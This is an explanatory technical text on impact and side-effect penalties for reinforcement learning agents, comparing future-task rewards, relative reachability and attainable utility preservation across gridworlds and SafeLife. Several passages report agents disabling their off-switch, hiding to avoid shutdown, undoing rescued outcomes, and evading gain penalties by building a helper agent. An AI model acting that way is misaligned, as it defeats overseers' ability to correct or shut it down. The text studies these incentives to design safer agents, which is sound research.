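In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, this is the smaller of the two agents' separate values:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

For example, let γ be 0.95, and suppose the agent is three steps from a goal and the reference agent is five steps away. The separate values are 0.95³ (0.857) and 0.95⁵ (0.774). The task counts for the smaller value, 0.774, so the agent gains nothing by being closer than the reference agent. If the distances are swapped, the task still counts for 0.774, but doing nothing would have earned 0.857, so the agent loses about 0.08. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the task counts for 0 whatever the agent does.

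In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step and can't return to x₀, so the goal x₀ no longer counts. If both goals are equally likely, letting the person eat still earns 0.475 · β after the first step. The reward for stopping the person changes to 0.451 · β, because the agent is one step further from x₁ than the reference agent.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in every deterministic environment, no policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. The larger of the two distances to a goal is at least the reference agent's distance, so no policy can earn more than γ^Nᵢ(s′) for that goal at any step. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly this maximum. Summing over all goals and steps gives the result.

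The last part of the proof fails when chance plays a role, because two runs of the same policy can end in different states. Suppose a visitor enters the room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over the vase. If the agent does nothing and the two runs are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that the vase stays whole in both. If the agent guards the vase, this rises to 90 per cent. Ignoring travel time, the agent therefore earns a higher bonus for guarding the vase on every goal that needs it whole, which gives it an incentive to interfere again.

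Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar visitor and argue that the agent should leave the visitor alone in the unlucky 10 per cent of cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90. This requires comparing what happens with what would have happened on the same occasion, so both runs must share the same chance events. In a simulator, this can be done by reusing the random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do it elsewhere.

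### The tie to relative reachability

The repaired bonus is almost the same thing as relative reachability, the penalty that the same group proposed in 2018. For numbers x and y, min(x, y) equals y − max(y − x, 0). Applying this to every goal, with a uniform F, gives

average of Vᵢ(s, s′) = average of Vᵢ(s′) − d(s; s′)

where d is the relative reachability penalty. The first term on the right depends only on the reference agent, which the real agent can't influence, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is the penalty d. Krakovna and colleagues note that the two methods produce the same incentives in deterministic worlds.

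The penalties still differ in timing. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues applied the full penalty at every step until the episode ended, so an agent that had already done some damage could reduce its total penalty by finishing sooner. The factor D removes that incentive.

The main advance is therefore the justification. The earlier formula averaged losses of reachability because this seemed a sensible way to measure damage. The new version takes an average because the next task is uncertain, and it subtracts only losses because it must not reward interference. The state weights that people could supply through feedback in the earlier measure become the task probabilities F(i).

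### Results with exact values

Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus in four types of gridworld. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or collecting a coin.

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The fastest path to the goal leaves the dish alone. Interference means taking a longer path in order to move the dish off the belt.
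- In Vase, the shortest path runs into a vase, and a longer one goes round it.
- Box is the grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which the shortest path pushes a box into a corner.
- Soko-coin is based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent has to collect every coin, and it gets to them faster if it pushes boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

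The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other grids) per episode. The Soko-coin results are for the version with two boxes and two coins.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

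Krakovna and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning (γ = 0.99) for a million episodes in Soko-coin and 50,000 in the other grids. The figures are averages over ten random seeds and the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring. For each bonus, they used the highest β at which the agent still earned the full task reward. Every agent converged to the optimal policy for its bonus, so the differences in the table come from the bonuses, not from incomplete training.

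Reversibility succeeds in Vase, where the agent can complete the task without doing anything irreversible. In Box and Soko-coin, the agent loses the reversibility reward whatever route it takes, so it behaves as if there were no bonus. Reversibility also succeeds in Sushi, but this is not evidence of good design, because the belt moves the dish at every step and makes the starting state unreachable. The reversibility reward is therefore always 0 and gives the agent no reason to do anything.

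Without the reference agent, the future-task method prevents all the side effects but causes interference in Sushi, as the theory predicts. Adding the reference agent removes the interference and leaves the other results unchanged. The experiment confirms the theory where it applies, but it couldn't have shown the problem with chance events because the grids are deterministic.

Even the exact version is partly approximate. The agent estimated the bonus from a sample of ten future tasks instead of computing the full sum. It also learned the effect of the no-op from experience, and assumed that the no-op would change nothing in states where the agent hadn't yet tried it. Results were similar when Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of the no-op.

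The method's main drawback is that it needs an optimal policy for every possible goal. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and only a version that estimated the values with a neural network could run. One of the referees objected to this requirement and asked why anyone who had all those policies would still need help with writing rewards. They would still need it because policies for reaching every state don't specify which state people want.

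### When the true reward arrives late

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer's reward for the current task is correct but incomplete, and that a different task follows. A designer may instead have written the wrong reward and plan to correct it later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this case as a *delayed specification game* between a human who knows the true reward R and an agent who knows only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At some random step t, the human reveals R, and the agent acts optimally for it from then on. The problem is to decide how the agent should act before step t, while it learns nothing more about R.

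Let R̄(s) be the average of R(s) over the distribution, and V̄(s) the average of the optimal values V_R(s). Before the revelation, the agent can expect R̄ at each step. At step t, it can expect V̄(s_t) from there on. Its total expected reward is therefore the average, over t and over the states it visits, of

Σ over i < t of γⁱ · R̄(s_i) + γᵗ · V̄(s_t)

So the best policy balances reward now against the ability to do well at many possible rewards later. If the human has the same chance p of revealing R at every step, the agent can treat the whole game as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

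R̄(s) + p/(1 − p) · V̄(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p) · γ. This makes the problem much easier, since games with hidden information are in general extremely hard to solve. The formula has the same form as the basic future-task reward, with a task term plus a weighted average of optimal values. Turner, in his dissertation, reads the penalty weight as p/(1 − p), the odds that the agent learns the true reward at any given step. A designer who expects to reveal it after ten steps on average would set p to 0.1 and the weight to 0.11.

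Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward as approximately a special case, in which the possible rewards are 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere, with every state equally likely. The match is loose because R̄ is the same in every state under that distribution, so the game gives the agent no current task and the best policy simply maximises V̄. Recovering the bonus of Krakovna and colleagues requires the agent to earn a known reward before step t and an unknown one afterwards. The derivation still works with this change, but it then describes a second task rather than the correction of a faulty reward.

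The game doesn't justify the reference agent. Turner and colleagues show that the designer can subtract the value expected under a baseline policy from V̄(s). This makes the formula look much more like an impact penalty but leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent's actions can't affect what would have happened by default, so the subtracted value is a constant. In Sushi, if every state is an equally likely goal, the game would therefore support using the basic bonus, and so an agent that takes the dish away.

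Whether that is a fault depends on the distribution. If people might want the dish later as much as they want the person to eat it, saving it is reasonable. Taking it away seems wrong because we know that the person should have their meal, which a uniform distribution leaves out. A better distribution would remove some of the interference without a reference agent. Designers seldom have such a distribution, so the reference agent is useful, but it is an extra rule that does not follow from uncertainty about the reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

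The game also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the human reveals the reward. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, to better pursue its current objective. It may also move too far away for anyone to reach it easily. Increasing V̄ can therefore be a bad idea when correction matters most.

They used the game to compare AUP with an unpenalized agent in Options and Damage, two of the levels from *Conservative Agency*. After each agent had followed its policy for ten steps, they calculated how much of a held-out reward it had earned and could still earn.

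When the held-out reward was the same as the hidden score in those levels, AUP scored 472 points more in Options and 495 more in Damage. These differences are large because the agent loses reward for the side effect at every later step. When that reward was negated, AUP scored only 2 points less in Options and 20 less in Damage, so it kept almost all of its ability to pursue the opposite goal.

The results on random rewards were weaker. Across 1,000 of these rewards, AUP did better 78 per cent of the time in Options, with an average gain of 15.59 points, but only 49 per cent of the time in Damage, with an average gain of 1.22. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test also favoured AUP, because its 20 auxiliary rewards came from the same distribution as the held-out rewards. An average gain of 1.22 on values that can reach 250 means that knocking the person out of the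 level in Damage hardly affects how much an agent can collect on a typical random reward.

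## Choosing the baseline and the direction of change to penalise

AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's previous state, while the future-task reward uses a reference agent that starts at the beginning of the episode. AUP also penalises both gains and losses in ability, whereas the future-task reward penalises only losses. Krakovna and colleagues argued in their work on relative reachability that the baseline and the measure of change are separate decisions. A designer can combine any baseline with any measure, and each choice has its own faults.

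A baseline represents what happens by default, which may be good or bad. In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues explain that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they are not its side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related distinction. Research on side effects typically uses a no-action baseline to measure impact, and not as a standard for judging how well the agent performs. (If doing nothing is itself dangerous, as in a moving car, a baseline built on the no-op has further problems.)

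### Three baselines

At step t, a penalty can compare the agent's present state with one of these:

- the *starting state*, in which the episode began
- the *inaction baseline*, the state that would exist at step t if the agent had taken the no-op from the start
- the *stepwise baseline*, the state that would exist at step t if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action

Armstrong and Levinstein used a variant of the inaction baseline in which nobody ever switches the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from a baseline in which the agent is present but does nothing, because an agent can affect its environment just by being there. For example, an idle robot can still block a corridor.

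Turner and colleagues explain what each baseline assumes about how the world comes to suit the designer's true aims. The starting state is the right comparison if someone has already arranged everything well. The inaction baseline suits a world where existing processes will arrange things well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people and processes that keep responding to what the agent does. Suppose a robot moves a bookshelf as part of its task, and someone then puts a desk in the empty space. The inaction baseline still has the bookshelf in its old place, so the robot has a reason to move it back. The stepwise baseline includes the new arrangement from the next step on.

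A starting-state baseline can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. In the Interference level, a pallet is moving towards a person. When it arrives, the agent's auxiliary values differ from those at the start, so the agent incurs a penalty. It can avoid this by blocking the pallet, and the starting-state version of AUP did so. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault with this baseline in an early version of Sushi, where the agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is the best score, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline because they took the dish off the belt. With the other two baselines, they scored close to 1.

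The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the pallet and the dish would also have moved without the agent. But it can lead to offsetting. In another grid, a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase differs from the baseline and incurs a penalty at every remaining step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Reducing the penalty weight doesn't help, because putting the vase back forfeits no reward, so even a tiny penalty is worth avoiding.

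A measure that counts only losses can still penalise an unbroken vase, because discounting makes states that take more steps to reach count as less reachable. In the baseline the vase is already broken, whereas an agent that has rescued it would first have to break it to reach the broken-vase states. If that takes five steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of those states falls from 1 to 0.95. With γ at 1, the agent loses no reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues found that it left the vase off the belt. When relative reachability also counted gains, the agent put the vase back even at γ = 1, because the rescue had made states reachable that were unreachable in the baseline.

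The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, in the same step that the agent receives any reward for it. From the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties that used this baseline passed the test.

### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline has the opposite weakness, because it also exempts damage that the agent has already set in motion. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. When it later breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the two states being compared are the same.

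Krakovna and colleagues also give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. This is less of a problem for penalties based on optimal values, because if the agent can't catch the vase, the value of every goal that needs it falls as soon as the agent lets go. The one-step comparison mainly misses harm that the agent could still prevent by switching to the auxiliary task at the next step, as with the vase on the belt and the off-switch in Correction.

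In that level, as explained earlier, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 250, because an agent that waits for one step can still disable it at the next. Turner and colleagues value disabling the switch at once at 1/(1 − γ), and waiting at γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996, the penalty is therefore

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 250 − 249 = 1

SCALE is 249, so at λ = 0.67 the deduction is less than 0.003, and the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal.

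The one-step penalty may be even smaller than Turner and colleagues calculate. Their auxiliary reward is 1 in every state except shutdown, and the agent is still switched on while it waits, so it should earn 1 for that step too. Both Q-values would then be 250, making the penalty 0. In either case, the agent is penalised little or not at all for preventing its own shutdown.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent uses a model of the environment to simulate two branches. In one it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The penalty compares the auxiliary values at the ends of the branches. In Correction, this raises the penalty to about 250.

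A comparison at a single later step misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore take a weighted average over all later steps. For each auxiliary goal with value function V, they define the *rollout value* of a state as

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ over k ≥ 0 of γᵏ · V(state reached from s after k no-ops)

and the penalty compares rollout values instead of ordinary ones. Suppose a goal has a value of 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and a vase on the belt breaks after two steps. With the vase on the belt, the rollout value is (1 − γ) · (1 + γ), or 1 − γ². If the agent had left the vase where it was, the rollout value would be 1. The difference is γ², or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. A breakage a hundred steps later would still count for 0.37.

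Rollouts require a model that can predict the effects of doing nothing, from any state and for many steps. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the no-op, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents also had perfect models. Krakovna and colleagues computed the rollout values recursively, which requires a deterministic environment. They had no results for the stepwise baseline on the off-switch level because that level is not deterministic. The agent also needs accurate auxiliary values for the states where the rollouts end, which it may seldom have visited during training.

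Lindner and colleagues also point out that the agent must do nothing in the rollout after its first action, so a robot that jumps can't prepare to land. The rollout may end in a crash, and the agent is then penalised for a jump that would have been harmless. They suggest that the agent should instead follow another policy after the first action, such as its current one.

Naiff and Goel conclude that evaluating a plan of several steps, instead of a single action, is equivalent to using an inaction baseline that starts at the current step and runs for the length of the plan. The agent can then offset its actions within that period, and the penalty misses any harm afterwards. Even so, they think this might be a reasonable compromise. Undoing a recent change is often useful, but people may have made decisions that depend on an old one, so undoing it can cause severe harm.

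### Why rollouts leave the door open

Krakovna and colleagues devised an example in which an agent ought to undo something it has done. The agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It can prevent this by closing the door before it walks on.

Let c be the penalty for losing the vase. If we ignore the small effects of moving about, the penalties for each action are as follows.

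| Action | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline from the start of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | c, because the rollout predicts a broken vase | 0, because the vase is still whole |
| Leaving it open | 0, because the vase will break by default | c, once the vase breaks |
| Closing it | 0 if only losses count, c if gains count too | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. The agent has even more reason to do this under AUP, which also penalises gains. If the agent closed the door, it would save a vase that would otherwise break, and AUP would penalise it a second time.

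The inaction baseline is always the state in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole. The penalty therefore depends on whether the vase breaks, which gives the agent an incentive to close the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline policy from the start of the episode.

Their method needs no rollouts if the harm happens during the task, but the comparison stops when the task ends. Suppose the agent leaves the door open on its way to the shop, and the wind takes an hour to knock the vase over, which is long enough for the agent to return and close the door. When the task ends, the agent can still achieve every goal that needs the vase, so the penalty is small even if nobody ever sends it back to close the door.

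An inaction baseline that starts from the beginning of the episode also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and breaking the vase is not part of that purpose, so it should undo the effect of opening the door. In the conveyor belt case, saving the vase is the purpose, so the agent should leave it rescued. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo either effect, while the inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo both.

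Their solution is to encode the difference in the task reward. The designer can give the agent a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then end these rewards, so the agent keeps it safe as long as the reward it would lose is larger than the penalty it would avoid.

Krakovna and colleagues consider this reasonable because the designer has to define success anyway. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

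- The states after a task is complete can still contain harmful side effects. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept that harm.
- Many tasks have no single point of completion and earn reward throughout the episode.
- An agent that goes on earning reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being shut down.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to undo anything caused by reaching its goal, but it could undo its other effects. This requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal state, and they leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

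They also point out that both no-op baselines have trouble in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement can lead to a very different future from doing nothing. If the penalty counts all these differences, the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight is low, and with a low weight it may cause real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing outcome probabilities, averaged over disturbances the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing two particular futures. Penalties based on attainable values already avoid part of this problem, because a change in the weather affects them only if it changes what the agent can achieve.

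### Penalising gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues justify penalising an agent for becoming more capable on the grounds that people must be able to give it the right goal, and may need to shut it down first to do so. The gain in capability would not be a concern if the agent were already pursuing the right goal.

Suppose the agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing, and it can avoid this by hiding in the factory. Compared with shutdown, hiding increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone therefore does not penalise hiding, while a penalty on absolute change penalises the full increase. Penalising absolute change also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when nobody else is about to, since it would lose the same abilities. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to cause it.

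Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility penalties on an off-switch level with the inaction baseline. Agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains. This result depends on shutdown ending the episode. It does not hold in a similar level from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the interrupted agent gets stuck instead.

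In the same tests, all the agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas the starting-state version of AUP disabled it in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Different penalty weights may explain the discrepancy. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300 and kept the best one for each level. Turner and colleagues used a weight (λ) of 0.67 and report that starting-state AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

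Krakovna and colleagues warn, however, that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers, while doing its task, how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A penalty on all change would discourage the agent from removing it, even though it should.

A penalty on gains is also easier to evade. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can build a second agent and let it acquire the power, because the penalty measures only the first agent's own abilities. A penalty on losses doesn't have this loophole, since an agent that builds a helper is still penalised for losing its own abilities.

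*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but replaces the absolute measure with a penalty on negative effects alone, on the grounds that only those need preventing. Turner and colleagues' argument implies that such a penalty gives an agent no reason to accept being shut down.

### Testing the choices one at a time

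Turner and colleagues measured the effect of each choice in the five gridworlds described earlier, using an *ablation study*, which changes one part of a method at a time. The full version of AUP has a stepwise baseline, counts absolute change and uses rollouts. Two variants change only the baseline, one to the starting state and the other to inaction. A third variant penalises only losses. Relative reachability differs from full AUP in both choices because it uses an inaction baseline and counts only losses.

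| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with planning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model-free AUP | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting-state AUP | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Decrease-only AUP | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
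| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Q-learning without a penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

In Options and Damage, every agent with a penalty passes, so neither the baseline nor the direction of change makes a difference there.

Correction is the hardest level, and only full AUP and inaction AUP pass it. Both penalise gains in value, and both compare the agent with one that does nothing until the switch shuts it down. Decrease-only AUP and relative reachability fail because avoiding shutdown doesn't lower any value. Model-free AUP fails because it looks only one step ahead and so misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues attribute starting-state AUP's failure to the same problem.

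In Offset, the two agents with an inaction baseline fail because they put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. Relative reachability passes if the discount factor γ is 1, as Krakovna and colleagues had found and Turner and colleagues note. In Interference, only starting-state AUP fails, because it blocks the pallet.

Only a planner with a perfect model of the next nine steps passed all five levels. It used the auxiliary values that model-free AUP had learned from experience, not exact ones. Rollout length made little difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events. Model-free AUP, which had the same learned values but no model to look ahead with, failed Correction. An agent in a larger world would have to learn its model too, and the ablation did not test how errors in the model would affect the penalty.

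Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised absolute change, and Turner repeated this in his dissertation. Their ablation varied only AUP, but Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability with both choices. It passed Sushi, the conveyor-belt vase and the box grid, which correspond to three of the five levels (Interference, Offset and Options). The advantage of AUP in the table therefore comes from its baseline and its direction of change, not from using random rewards instead of goal states.

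None of the five levels resembles the Door example. An agent fails Offset if it undoes the result of its task, but no level requires an agent to undo its own damage. If Turner and colleagues had included such a level, full AUP would probably have failed it and inaction AUP passed it.

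## Choosing the auxiliary tasks and training their value networks

The gridworld agents could store their auxiliary values in tables. In a larger environment, a network has to estimate them, and its accuracy depends on which auxiliary tasks the designer picks.

### Rewards that a network can learn

Turner and colleagues' random reward functions assign each state an independent number. A gridworld has only a few dozen states, so the agent can visit each one often enough to learn its value. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid come alive, die or stay unchanged depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Its reward depends on cells of certain colours but not on green ones, so damage to green patterns counts as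 a side effect.

SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent that trains for 5 million steps sees fewer than one in 200 of them. A network can usually estimate values for unseen states because it gives similar estimates for similar states. But if each state's reward is an independent random number, the reward in one state contains no information about the reward in another, however similar the states are. The best prediction for an unseen state is then the average, 0.5. A network that predicts the average everywhere gives every action the same Q-value, so the AUP penalty is zero whether the agent destroys a pattern or walks round it.

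A usable auxiliary task therefore needs a reward that the program can compute from the agent's observations and that changes gradually with them. The agent must also receive enough of this reward during training to learn how to get more, and the value of the task must change when something breaks. These demands conflict. In the living room, a reward for standing by the window is easy to learn, but a broken vase doesn't affect it. Making the reward depend on the exact condition of every object would capture every breakage, but the task would take much longer to learn.

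The designer could choose the tasks by hand. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. A later agent with a more ambitious task would use these three Q-functions as its auxiliary set, and would incur a penalty for anything that affects vases, cleanliness or the equipment. They speculate that a few loosely relevant rewards like these would be enough in environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The designer still has to think of the tasks, but each one covers many side effects. For example, many kinds of accidents make a floor harder to keep clean. Turner and colleagues did not test the idea.

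### Compressing the screen to one number

The SafeLife experiments instead derived the auxiliary reward from the agent's observations, without using any information about the task or the green cells.

Each run uses eight randomly generated levels. For the first 100,000 steps, or 12,500 in each level, the agent acts at random and the program stores what appears on the screen. A full screen has 350 × 350 × 3, or 367,500, numbers. The program shrinks each image by averaging neighbouring pixels and keeps only their brightness.

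It then trains a *variational autoencoder* on these pictures. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into a short code, and a second, the decoder, tries to redraw the picture from the code alone. Training adjusts both networks to make the redrawn picture match the original. Because the code is far smaller than the picture, the encoder learns to keep the information that helps most with redrawing and discard the rest.

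In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a range of codes instead of a single one. The range is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the decoder works from a random draw. For a code of one number, the usual loss is

loss = redrawing error + ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The second term is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It grows when the mean moves away from zero or the spread becomes very small, so the encoder can't give each picture its own exact code. The decoder has to cope with slightly random codes, which works best if neighbouring codes stand for similar pictures. This gives the code some of the regularity that an auxiliary reward needs. (The SafeLife experiments used a continuous Bernoulli autoencoder, which treats brightness as any value between 0 and 1 instead of as on or off.)

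The encoder has six hidden layers, which narrow from 512 neurons to 128. The description of the training gives 100 passes through the stored pictures, while the list of settings gives 50. Afterwards the program discards the decoder and uses the encoder's output as the auxiliary reward:

R₁(s) = E(s)

where E(s) is the single number that the encoder returns for the screen in state s.

Nobody chooses what this number represents. With eight levels, it probably reflects mainly which level the agent is in and where it is standing, because these change the screen most. A few green cells take up little of the screen, so they may barely affect the number. Destroying them can still change the auxiliary Q-value, but only by changing which screens the agent can reach later.

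Even the sign of the encoder's output E(s) is arbitrary, because an encoder that returned −E(s), with a matching decoder, would have the same loss. It is therefore a matter of chance whether the auxiliary task is to make the screen look more like one kind of picture or its opposite. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* calls for better ways of interpreting the auxiliary Q-functions.

The researchers also tried longer codes of 4, 16 and 64 numbers, which can hold more detail. They multiplied each number by a random weight between 0 and 1 and used the sum as the reward. These rewards were harder for agents to learn, which presumably made the Q-functions less accurate. But a single number may be too little when there are many levels. The researchers suspect that the encoder can't represent all the levels properly, which makes the reward noisy and hard to learn.

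### Training the Q-network and freezing it

The agent spends the next million steps learning to maximise the auxiliary reward, using a modified version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO trains a network that gives a probability for each action. After the agent has acted for a while, PPO calculates an advantage A for each action it took. The advantage is how much better things went than a second network, the value network, had predicted. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

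PPO limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A)

where clip(ρ) is ρ kept between 0.8 and 1.2 at the setting for SafeLife. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain until the agent has collected new data.

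The value network in ordinary PPO estimates V(s), the value of a state. AUP has to compare two actions in the same state, so the researchers replaced V(s) with a Q-function. They also set the discount factor to 0.97, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in the gridworlds. A reward a hundred steps away keeps 5 per cent of its undiscounted value at 0.97 and 67 per cent at 0.996. The SafeLife penalty therefore mostly measures what the agent can achieve soon.

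The program then freezes the Q-network and starts training a new policy on the penalised reward.

| Steps | How the agent acts | Networks in training |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | At random | Autoencoder |
| Next 1 million | To earn the auxiliary reward | Auxiliary policy and its Q-network |
| Last 3.9 million | To earn the penalised reward | New policy only |

The penalised reward is the same as in the gridworlds, except that the program divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards instead of by SCALE. With the default of one auxiliary reward, this gives

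R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)|

At every step, the program computes both Q-values with the frozen network and subtracts their difference, weighted by a λ that grows during training. It needs no simulator or rollouts.

The paper doesn't explain why it drops SCALE, but SCALE has to be positive, and the encoder can return negative numbers. Without SCALE, the size of the penalty depends on the size of the encoder's output.

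The training schedule varied slightly between tasks. In one task with more green cells, every agent trained for an extra million steps. In another, certain cells keep producing new living cells at random. For that task, the autoencoder and the Q-network trained on levels with and without these cells, while the new policy trained for 2 million steps on levels without them and then for 1.9 million on the harder levels with them.

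A trial took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for plain PPO, although both lasted 5 million steps. Each additional auxiliary reward would add another million steps. PPO learns from data that its current policy has collected, so experience from one auxiliary task can't train the Q-network for another. Thirty auxiliary rewards, the default in the gridworlds, would take 30 million steps before the main task began.

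### Whose values the network learns

The definition of AUP uses optimal Q-values, Q\*, and Q-learning aims at these because its target assumes the best next action. PPO's Q-network instead estimates how well the current auxiliary policy, ψ, does after the first action:

Q^ψ(s, a) = r + γ · Σ over a′ of ψ(a′ | s′) · Q^ψ(s′, a′)

where ψ(a′ | s′) is the probability that ψ takes action a′ in state s′. Suppose that the next state offers two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 2, and ψ picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum is 10, but the average under ψ is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 8.

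Q^ψ can never be higher than Q\*, and the two agree only if ψ acts optimally. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that its learned Q-function is a stand-in for the optimal one. The network therefore measures the change in the reward one trained policy would collect, not the change in the most the agent could collect. For example, if a policy never learned to arrange flowers, breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. More training brings ψ closer to an optimal policy, but a million steps don't guarantee optimality.

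### A random projection instead of an autoencoder

The researchers also tested a simpler reward that needs no autoencoder. At the start of training, the program gives every pixel of the reduced picture a random weight between 0 and 1. The auxiliary reward is the weighted sum of the pixels' brightness, a *random projection* of the picture onto a single number. The agent trains the Q-network for the first million steps and the new policy for the remaining 4 million.

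This random reward is much easier to learn than an independent random number for each state, because similar pictures have similar rewards. Changing one pixel changes the sum by at most that pixel's weight.

Because all the weights are positive, however, the reward depends mostly on how bright the screen is, so the auxiliary task is close to "make the screen brighter" whichever weights the program draws. If 100 pixels are fully lit and the rest are dark, the reward is typically about 50, give or take 3. With 200 lit pixels it is about 100. The rewards for two equally bright pictures with quite different patterns differ by only about 4.

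In most of the tests, the random projection prevented fewer side effects than the autoencoder did. The researchers suggest that the encoder may give the reward more structure. But they list a λ of 0.001 for the random projection, while λ rose to 0.1 for the autoencoder. A smaller λ may suit a reward with larger values, but because λ also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of reward.

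A trial with the random projection took 7.5 GPU-hours. Since this version leaves out only the autoencoder, most of the extra GPU time over plain PPO probably comes from the auxiliary Q-network.

### One network for many goals

The future-task reward uses goal states as its auxiliary tasks, so the designer doesn't have to invent rewards for them. The difficulty is the number of goals, which Krakovna and colleagues handle with a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a network that takes the goal as an input. Goals close together take a similar number of steps to reach, so what the network learns about one helps it with the others.

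Their UVFA consists of two small networks. The start network turns the agent's state s into a list of five numbers, u(s), and the goal network turns the goal g into another five, h(g). Each network has one hidden layer of 30 neurons. The estimated value is

V(s, g) = sigmoid(u(s) · h(g)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

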